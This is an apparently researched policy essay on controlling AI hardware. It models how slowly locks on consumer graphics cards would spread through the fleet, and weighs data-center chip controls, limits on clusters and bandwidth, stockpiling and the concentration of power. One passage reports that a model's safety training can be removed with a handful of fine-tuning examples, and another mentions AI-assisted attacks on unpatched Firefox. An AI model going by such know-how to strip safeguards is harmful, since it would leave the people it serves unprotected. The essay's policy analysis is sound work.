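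*number of unlocked devices = number at the deadline × e^(−rt)*

*unlocked share of the fleet = e^(−(r + g)t)*

The constant *e* is about 2.718, and both rates compound continuously. Growth lowers the share of devices that are unlocked by adding locked ones to the total, but it doesn't take any unlocked devices out of use.

If the average device lasts 6 years, *r* is 1/6, or about 17 percent a year. If the fleet doesn't grow, the lock covers half of it 4.2 years after the deadline and 90 percent after 13.8 years. With the three-year lead time, that is 7.2 and 16.8 years from the start of lawmaking. If lawmaking began in December 2026, the lock would reach half the fleet in early 2034 and 90 percent in late 2043.

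If the fleet grows 15 percent a year, those dates move up to early 2032 and early 2037. But the fleet grows by 57 percent during the lead time, and all the added machines are unlocked. If there are 20 million capable machines today (estimates range from roughly 8 million to 52 million), about 31 million unlocked machines would be in use at the deadline, and about 9 million would remain when 90 percent of the fleet had the lock. Without growth, only 2 million would remain at the 90 percent mark.

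The table shows results under different assumptions. The last column gives the unlocked devices still in use when the lock reaches 90 percent, as a share of all capable devices in use today.

| Lead time | Average life | Growth a year | Half covered after | 90% covered after | Unlocked devices left at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 years | None | 7.2 years | 16.8 years | 10% of today's fleet |
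| 3 years | 6 years | 15% | 5.2 years | 10.3 years | 47% |
| 3 years | 4 years | None | 5.8 years | 12.2 years | 10% |
| 3 years | 10 years | None | 9.9 years | 26.0 years | 10% |
| 3 years | 10 years | 15% | 5.8 years | 12.2 years | 62% |
| 1 year | 6 years | None | 5.2 years | 14.8 years | 10% |
| 6 years | 6 years | None | 10.2 years | 19.8 years | 10% |

The 90 percent figures are less reliable because they depend on how many people keep very old devices. The formula assumes every device has the same chance of going out of use each year, whatever its age. If everyone instead replaced each device exactly six years after buying it, the lock would cover half the fleet after six years and all of it after nine, including the lead time. Actual replacement probably falls between these two patterns.

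### How long devices stay in use

There is little good evidence on how long home graphics cards last. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chips wear out at a rate of 0.3 a year. It bases this on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, if the fleet didn't grow, a lock would cover 90 percent of it in under 11 years, including the lead time.

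However, many of Titan's GPUs failed unusually early, and replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. Chips in a supercomputer also run much harder than chips in a gaming PC. Epoch AI considers 3 to 6 years a likely lifespan for Nvidia's data-center chips.

Rising demand could keep chips in use longer, because owners have little reason to scrap a chip whose rental price is rising. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than chips have improved.

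In this model, a device is out of use only when nobody can run it anymore. A gamer who upgrades usually sells the old card, and the buyer gets an unlocked one. Cards with 24 GB of memory were expensive when new and still sell well, so they are less likely than cheap cards to be thrown away. If locked cards became the norm, unlocked ones would probably be worth more to people who want to run models. An average life of 6 years may therefore be too low an estimate for the machines that matter most.

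### A check against Windows 11

The closest precedent for a security requirement spreading through home computers is Windows 11, which officially requires a trusted platform module. Microsoft made the current version of the module mandatory in new Windows PC models in July 2016. It announced in June 2021 that Windows 11 would require the module, released the system that October, and ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

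Counting from its release, Windows 11 spread faster than the model predicts. With a 6-year life and no growth, the model gives 55 percent for July 2026. StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, put Windows 11 at 53.51 percent of Windows desktops in July 2025 and 68.93 percent in July 2026, according to DoNews' *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首*. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* reported in October 2026 that the system had taken five years to pass 70 percent.

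But Windows 11's release date is the wrong starting point for a hardware rule, because many people upgraded for free on PCs that already contained the required module. Hales (2026), in *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*, reports that gamers passed the same 70% mark in June. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* argues that they were not rushing to buy new hardware, and cites the continued popularity of the RTX 3060. Even someone who replaces a desktop PC can move the old graphics card into the new one.

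A better test is how many PCs are *able* to run Windows 11. In November 2025, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors that about 500 million of the world's 1.5 billion PCs could not, and that another 500 million could but hadn't been upgraded. Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, and suitable ones became common around the start of 2018. Almost eight years later, about two-thirds of PCs met the requirements. The model gives 73 percent, and would match Clarke's figure if it assumed an average life of about 7 years. His numbers are rough, and Dell profits when people replace old PCs, but based on them, the model's basic assumptions seem reasonable or slightly optimistic.

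The two sources disagree about how many people use Windows 11, because StatCounter gives more weight to PCs that visit many websites. Its monthly figures are also noisy. DoNews' *Windows 10市场份额回升至28.1%，Win11微降至69.92%* gives a peak of 71.84 percent in May 2026, almost three points above July's figure. The owners of about 40 million PCs are unlikely to have gone back to Windows 10 in two months.

Microsoft could also pressure people who didn't switch. In October 2026, Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* attributed the latest moves mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. Microsoft doubles the price of extended security updates for businesses each year. A lock on inference would instead give people who run local models a reason to keep their old devices, because those would do more than the new ones.

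Microsoft's sequence, in which the part was installed years before any software required it, could also work for AI chips. CNAS points out that a government doesn't have to use the necessary security features as soon as chips contain them. If chipmakers installed an inactive control today, a government that needed it in 2034 would already have it in many devices. Buyers might still avoid chips with a control that someone could switch on later.

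### Few of the operations, most of the devices

Data-center chips lose importance much faster than home computers because companies keep adding so much new capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. Adding their estimate of 1 to 4 years for design work, chips with built-in controls would displace the others in 3.7 to 7.9 years. The old chips may still work by then, but they would be too small a share of the total to matter for training the best models.

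Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The more recent *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

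The next table compares the two kinds of hardware. It assumes that total AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and, to be cautious, that old data-center chips are never retired. For home devices, it assumes an average life of 6 years.

| Years after the deadline | Home devices still unlocked, no growth | Home devices still unlocked, 15% growth | AI computing power still unlocked |
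|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 72% | 53% | 16% |
| 4 | 51% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 37% | 15% | 0.4% |

Ansari's four years of deployment would therefore cover more than 97 percent of AI computing power, but only about half of a home fleet that isn't growing.

Old data-center chips may fall behind even faster for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured chips' capacity to run AI agents and found that it grew nearly twice as much as their raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity. The measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which limit inference in large systems.

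Home computers provide only a small share of total AI computing power. An RTX 3090 does about a seventh as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. If all 20 million capable home machines were that fast, they would equal about 2.9 million H100s, or 5 percent of the roughly 60 million that Epoch AI's growth estimate implies for the end of 2026. If the total then grew 2.5-fold each year, the same machines would make up about 0.3 percent of it three years later.

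That share is a useful measure for a rule on training frontier models or running millions of AI agents. A company that needs a million H100s can't easily replace them with old gaming cards in other people's homes. For a rule meant to stop individuals from running a dangerous model, the number of devices matters more, because each person needs only one.

Delay also matters more when growth is fast. If total computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would increase almost sixteenfold during a three-year lead time, and all of the new chips would be unlocked. If growth then slowed to a factor of 1.5 each year, chips from before the deadline would still provide 20 percent of the total four years later. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending may not continue after 2026, since companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers.

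### Old devices get more useful

While old devices slowly go out of use, the models that run on them improve, as the rising GPQA scores of models for 24 GB cards showed. In the no-growth version of the projection, about 10 million of today's 20 million capable machines would still be unlocked in early 2034. If small models still trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, those machines could run models as good as the best public ones of 2033.

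If unlocked devices last 6 years on average, about 17 percent of them go out of service each year. If the usefulness of each remaining device grows faster than that, the unlocked fleet becomes more useful even as it shrinks. Nobody has a good single measure of usefulness, but recent progress in small models looks much faster than 17 percent a year.

Better models can also increase the number of capable devices, even if nobody buys new hardware. If a future model that fits in 16 GB were as good as today's best 24 GB models, the number of gaming PCs able to run a model of that quality in graphics memory would rise roughly four- to ninefold. The formula for unlocked devices leaves this out because it permanently excludes devices that have too little memory today.

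This trend can't continue indefinitely. A card's memory is fixed, and researchers don't know how much knowledge and skill will fit into 24 GB. Models may also get better results by writing much longer chains of reasoning, which would take an old device longer to finish. The estimate of a 6- to 12-month lag comes from a short period of unusually fast progress, so extending it to 2034 is speculative.

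A stronger objection is that the *output* of an old device loses value as the best models improve. If a home model in 2034 can find security flaws in software, companies that have been using better models for a year will already have fixed many of the same flaws. The same applies to any contest in which the other side has newer AI, such as trading shares or filtering spam.

The objection is weaker where the harm doesn't depend on having the best model. A better model elsewhere doesn't make instructions for producing a known pathogen less dangerous, unless it also helps people develop vaccines or detect outbreaks. In computer security, a fix protects only those who install it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched Firefox showed. Ansari cites research by Puri that found significant safety risks in models far smaller than those current rules cover.

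In everyday use, a good translation or a working program is about as useful to its owner whether or not someone else has a better model. H100 rental prices have risen, partly because new chips are scarce, but the rise also suggests that old chips can gain value as models improve. Old chips will therefore probably become more useful for most purposes, though less useful for competing with well-equipped opponents.

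### Buying before the deadline

Buyers could use a three-year lead time to stock up before the rule took effect. In 2023, Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected tighter American export controls, which came that October. Similarly, manufacturers raised production before the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994, and the ban let owners keep the rifles they already had.

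In the model's simple estimate, if people who would have bought a device in the first year after the deadline buy it a year earlier, almost no locked devices are sold in that first year, and every later date is delayed by a year. If people buy a year's worth of extra devices and keep their old ones, the number of unlocked devices rises by about 17 percent and takes about 11 months longer to fall to any given level.

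Few gamers would buy a card three years early because of a restriction on AI. The most likely stockpilers are those who most want unlocked hardware, including small companies that depend on local models and anyone planning to misuse such models. Modest stockpiling could therefore undermine the rule's purpose more than it reduces the rule's overall coverage.

A government could shorten the notice period, but then chipmakers wouldn't have time to redesign their products. It could also apply the rule by date of manufacture, which would stop factories from making more unlocked cards to sell later, but shops and distributors could still stockpile them beforehand.

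### Chips from makers outside the rule

So far, the model has assumed that every new device complies. If a share *m* of new devices comes from makers outside the rule, the unlocked share of the fleet never falls below *m*:

*unlocked share = m + (1 − m) × e^(−(r + g)t)*

With a three-year lead time, a six-year chip life and no growth, coverage reaches 90 percent after 16.8 years if *m* is zero and after 20.7 years if *m* is 5 percent. If *m* is 10 percent, coverage approaches 90 percent but never reaches it.

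This share is small today for data-center chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped by leading makers in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei, the only Chinese company it lists, shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s, or about 3 percent. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple also dominate home computers, though the Chinese company Moore Threads sells gaming cards with 16 GB of memory.

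The share could change within the period the model covers. Ansari reports wide disagreement about China's progress. One researcher describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another finds some Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development. He concludes that if hardware controls take years to develop, the United States and its allies may by then have lost the hold on chip manufacturing that they would need to require them.

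Home users need much less computing power than data centers do, so a foreign maker's unlocked card with 24 GB of memory and the speed of a 2020 RTX 3090 would be enough to attract them. If such cards made up 5 percent of new devices and the fleet grew 15 percent a year, the number of unlocked devices would fall for about ten years after the deadline and then rise again.

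## What can controls on data-center chips still limit?

Controls on data-center chips could limit how many AI agents a company or government runs at once and help keep future models off home computers. They could not stop someone from running a model that is already public. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a person can do with a few machines and a downloaded model.

### The case for leaving home computers alone

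Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of data-center chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. They would set a low threshold for registration, because a registry costs little to run and makes it easier to add stricter rules later. Inspectors would visit random sites to check that owners still had their chips and were not using them in an unregistered cluster.

Owners would then return some fraction of the chips to be fitted with a flexHEG enclosure and control processor. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version for existing chips in under two years. The census would miss some chips, especially if a government helped companies falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie think it could still reduce unaccounted computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer cards.

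Data-center chips fitted with controls could restrict inference in ways that a gaming card can't. They could run only approved models, or block the transfer of a model's weights to uncontrolled hardware. Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring operators to use a set amount of computing to supervise each model they deploy, so that nobody gains an advantage by supervising less. The chips could check how much computing went to supervision, but not whether the supervision was any good.

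Consumer GPUs would be exempt as long as governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or large company used consumer cards on a large scale. Because a recall is impractical, they think limits on new cards would achieve too little to justify the administrative costs and the harm to trade.

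One argument for controls on data-center chips is that whoever has the most computing power will probably stay ahead. Small models will keep improving, but the same advances usually improve large models too. On this view, a government only has to control the most advanced capabilities at any given time, and can let older ones spread.

### What if the weights are public?

The exemption is based on the premise that people with a few consumer cards are unlikely to get the weights of powerful models. That premise fits 2026 poorly, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months. Epoch AI compares the capability gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

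Open-weight models used to be much further behind closed ones. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into a score on which the best model of each period gets about 100. In the first period, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

Aarne and Petrie make their claim only for a world in which flexHEGs protect the development and deployment of AI, so the models people can download today don't refute it. Those models do show that an agreement on chips would also have to bar developers from publishing powerful weights, a rule that no chip can fully enforce.

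If governments agreed on such a rule, data-center controls could have a large indirect effect on home computers. Nearly all capable models are trained in data centers, so home users would be limited to weights that were already public or had leaked. Those models would still improve somewhat, because people could fine-tune them and write better software to run them.

If developers keep publishing strong weights, the only remaining argument for exempting consumer cards is that recalling them is impractical. That argument is still sound, but it is no reason to think the exempt cards are safe.

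### What the police would have to do

Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power could be a serious threat. In that case, they write, the world would have to rely on AI-supported intelligence agencies and law enforcement. When a model's weights are public, this fallback becomes the main protection against misuse by individuals.

Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with an AI company or cloud provider, so there would be little evidence at first. The model's own refusals would not help much either, because anyone with the weights can remove them by retraining the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A hardware limit that blocked such a small job would also block nearly everything else.

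Investigators would therefore have to watch for what the person does next, such as ordering laboratory supplies, breaking into a network or selling stolen data. Controls could also apply at that point. Aarne and Petrie suggest building flexHEGs into DNA synthesis machines to block sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens. These machines are far less common than gaming PCs, and their harmful use is easier to define.

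Arrests would come too late to stop some attacks. The GLM-5.3 Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported relied on the delay between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. An attacker could act during that delay and disappear before anyone investigated. The best defense would be for software companies to shorten it.

### How many agents each kind of hardware can run

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested how much work a gaming card can do for a small company. With an 8-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 2,000 tokens, one RTX 5090 ran 64 agent sessions at once, each at about 28 tokens a second. Real agents often need much longer prompts because they read files and web pages. With 16,000-token prompts, the card handled eight requests at once at about the same speed.

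In the agent test, two linked cards produced 1,492 tokens a second in total, against 1,683 for one card, because they spent so much time exchanging data. A rack of 32 cards would therefore do best running a separate copy of the model on each card.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured a peak of 8,155 tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, a data-center chip. That is only 18 percent more than Knoop and Holtmann's peak of 6,894 on the RTX 5090. Both tests used short prompts.

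The table assumes that the H100 keeps this 18 percent lead with longer prompts. This probably understates the H100's advantage, since it has three times as much memory and was using weights with twice as many bits.

| Hardware | Agents, 2,000-token prompts | Agents, 16,000-token prompts | Cost per million tokens written, 2,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home PC with one RTX 5090 | 64 | 8 | $0.03 if always busy, $0.23 at two hours a day |
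| Rack of 32 rented RTX 5090s | about 2,000 | about 260 | $0.05 |
| Data center with 10,000 rented H100s | about 760,000 | about 95,000 | $0.97 |

The home figures include the card's $2,000 price, spread over two years, and electricity at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, but not the rest of the PC. The rack's cost is based on the $0.31 an hour per card reported in *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper about training a small model on RTX 5090s. The H100's cost is based on Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour. According to Patil, reserved and spare capacity costs 30 to 70 percent of list prices, which would lower the H100's cost to between $0.29 and $0.68.

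Consumer cards are cheaper per token here because the 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to fit on them, but a model that size is a fairly weak agent. Data-center chips are better suited to large models and to serving enough customers to keep the chips busy. When Patil ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100, a million tokens cost $0.21 at full load but about $7.60 at one request a second. Someone who already owns a gaming card pays only for electricity, which comes to less than a cent per million tokens in the 64-agent test.

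### Which harms depend on volume

A million agents of the kind in the 64-session test would need about 15,600 RTX 5090s, which would draw up to 9 megawatts. With the longer prompts, they would need 125,000 cards and 72 megawatts. Nobody could run that many cards in a home, and an electricity company or a chip distributor would probably notice an operation of that size.

Controls on data centers can therefore affect anything that takes AI labor on this scale. A government might want to slow the replacement of workers across a whole industry, or stop a rival from running a huge number of AI researchers day and night. AI research also requires computing power for experiments, which makes it more dependent on data centers. Aarne and Petrie discuss capping each country's total data-center computing power to keep one country from getting too far ahead. Such a cap would require tracking chips but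 no new hardware on them.

A single company's use of AI is much harder to limit this way. A firm that replaced 1,000 customer-service workers with agents would need only 16 cards for short conversations, or 125 for long ones. Either set of cards would fit in an ordinary office building.

Some harms, such as social media propaganda, need very little computing power even at large scale. An RTX 5090 that generates 1,683 tokens a second produces 145 million a day, enough for 2.9 million social media posts of 50 tokens each. A propagandist would run out of convincing accounts long before running out of computing power, so the platforms are better placed to stop this than a chip regulator.

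Data-center controls do least to prevent harms that require only one good answer, such as a working attack on a hospital's software, help with a step in making a pathogen, or a convincing scam aimed at one rich person. These harms depend far more on the quality of the model than on the number of copies.

### Limits on clusters of unlocked chips

One option between exemption and control is to let people own unlocked chips but restrict how many they can connect. The main purpose would be to stop anyone from training new models outside the controlled data centers. *Puro-2B* describes a model trained on consumer cards for no more than $5,090.

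A more capable model would need a much larger cluster. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen3, would therefore take about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A cluster of 1,000 RTX 5090s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would take about three months and cost roughly $670,000 to rent. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and slow connections between the cards, so the real cost would be higher.

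Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between chips instead of the number of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to anything outside the group. The slow link can carry a model's input and output text, but not the much larger amount of data that chips have to exchange during training.

Computers can exchange far less data when running a model than when training one. Suppose two computers each hold half of a model and share a home network that carries 125 megabytes a second. For every token, the first might send the second a list of 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. If the same computers were training a model with 30 billion parameters in the simplest way, they would have to exchange about 60 gigabytes of corrections to the weights at each step, which would take eight minutes.

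Limits on connections therefore work well for restricting training but poorly for restricting inference. A cap on the number of chips could restrict inference more, but only for the largest models. A rack of 32 RTX 5090s has 1,024 GB of memory, enough for Amazon's Ergo at 4 bits, whereas 16 cards have 512 GB, too little to run it. But two owners with 16 cards each could split the model between them over the internet. The cap would not affect a model that fits on one card.

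### Records of who buys consumer cards

To detect stockpiling, Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If officials checked one card in 1,000, someone who bought 15,600 would almost certainly have at least one checked. The chance would be 3 percent for a buyer of 32 cards and 0.1 percent for a buyer of one. A large buyer could still avoid detection by purchasing through many small buyers, and the checks would miss second-hand sales.

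Stockpiled consumer GPUs could matter more for inference than for frontier training. Aarne and Petrie doubt that there are enough of them for a stockpile to compete with data centers. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years, and that better enforcement could cut that to about a third. It expected even such a stockpile to provide no more than about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. That supports Aarne and Petrie's view for frontier training. For inference, though, a million RTX 5090s could run 64 million of the small agents in Knoop and Holtmann's test, and the cards wouldn't need fast connections to each other.

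IAPS also recommended that exporters investigate suspicious buyers, and that chipmakers refuse support and warranty repairs for consumer cards used in data centers. Nvidia's driver license already prohibits many data-center uses of these cards. These measures would deter companies that need reliable service, but not someone running a few cards at home, which the license allows.

### Chips built for a narrower purpose

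Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on chips that can run anything, or on fast networking, so that most consumers would choose a more limited product, such as a games console. People who only play games would lose little, and fewer unlocked chips would reach the second-hand market.

The tax would probably have less effect on people who want to run models. A 5 percent tax on a $2,000 card is $100, a small part of what a local model can be worth to a business. A much higher tax would change more people's choices, but students, video editors and scientists who need a general-purpose computer would also pay it.

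Manufacturers already limit consumer cards in ways that mostly affect training. According to *Puro-2B*, the RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and Nvidia artificially halves the speed of the card's matrix circuits for one high-precision type of arithmetic. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since it would rather sell companies its more expensive data-center chips. *Puro-2B* still found the RTX 5090 the best value for its work, and the limits matter even less to one person using a chatbot on the card.

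### Caps on memory bandwidth

A cap on memory bandwidth would directly limit inference speed, but US export controls long left bandwidth out. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia responded to the first limits by selling China chips that were nearly identical to its best ones but had slower connections to other chips. A later rule covered fast memory chips but exempted those already attached to a processor, as ChinaTalk noted in April 2025. One possible justification, according to ChinaTalk, is that if China can buy American chips for inference, its own chipmakers earn less money to spend on developing training chips.

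Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, examined what chip designers could do within the export limits. Their best designs processed prompts only 4 percent faster than a restricted chip but generated text 27 percent faster, probably because the limits restricted arithmetic, which prompt processing depends on, much more than memory.

Ning and Wentzlaff conclude that rules should also specify features of a chip's architecture. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can differ widely in how fast they run a language model. Adding architectural limits narrowed this spread by a factor of up to 42.4, so a regulator could predict much better how fast a permitted chip would run one. They argue that such rules could produce gaming chips with inherently limited AI performance.

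Export controls already take bandwidth into account. According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second that also meet a limit on processing performance. The RTX 5090 has less than a third of that bandwidth.

A memory-bandwidth cap low enough to affect home users would be hard to impose without slowing games. At 360 GB per second, the bandwidth of the 12 GB RTX 3060, a card with enough memory could still generate up to 22 tokens a second with a dense 30-billion-parameter model, and up to 222 with a model that has 3 billion active parameters. Holding the second model to 5 tokens a second would require a cap of 8 GB per second, well below the bandwidth of an office PC. A looser cap would mainly reduce how many agents each new card could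 run, especially with long prompts.

Limiting the amount of memory would be more effective, because a model too large for the card's memory has to run partly from the PC's slower main memory. But IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops installing larger memory chips on consumer cards, so the firmware would also have to reject those chips. Neither kind of cap would affect cards already sold.

### Do tight limits concentrate power?

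Gomes argues that restricting access to AI makes most of the world more dependent on a few countries and companies. He cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, and that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs. A country without data centers with GPUs can still download an open-weight model and adapt it on ordinary servers. If a rule blocked that, the country's hospitals and ministries would have to send their data to a foreign provider or do without AI.

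He also expects restrictions to push people toward unmonitored tools. His evidence includes a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak support for an argument about hardware because it concerned public online tools, whose providers can keep records. A better example is the smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls.

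Gomes, who favors safeguards built into chips, objects to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative. He thinks subsidized access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them.

Aarne and Petrie also worry about abuse of power. They would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, never on personal communication devices. The consumer exemption is therefore valuable in itself, because it lets people run a model without permission from a government or company. It protects them only partly, since the largest models would still need data centers that someone else controls.

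Low cluster limits would weaken that protection for groups that are neither home users nor large companies. *Puro-2B* used gaming cards partly because policy and cost had put Nvidia's newest data-center chips out of reach. A strict limit on connecting consumer cards would have removed that alternative too.
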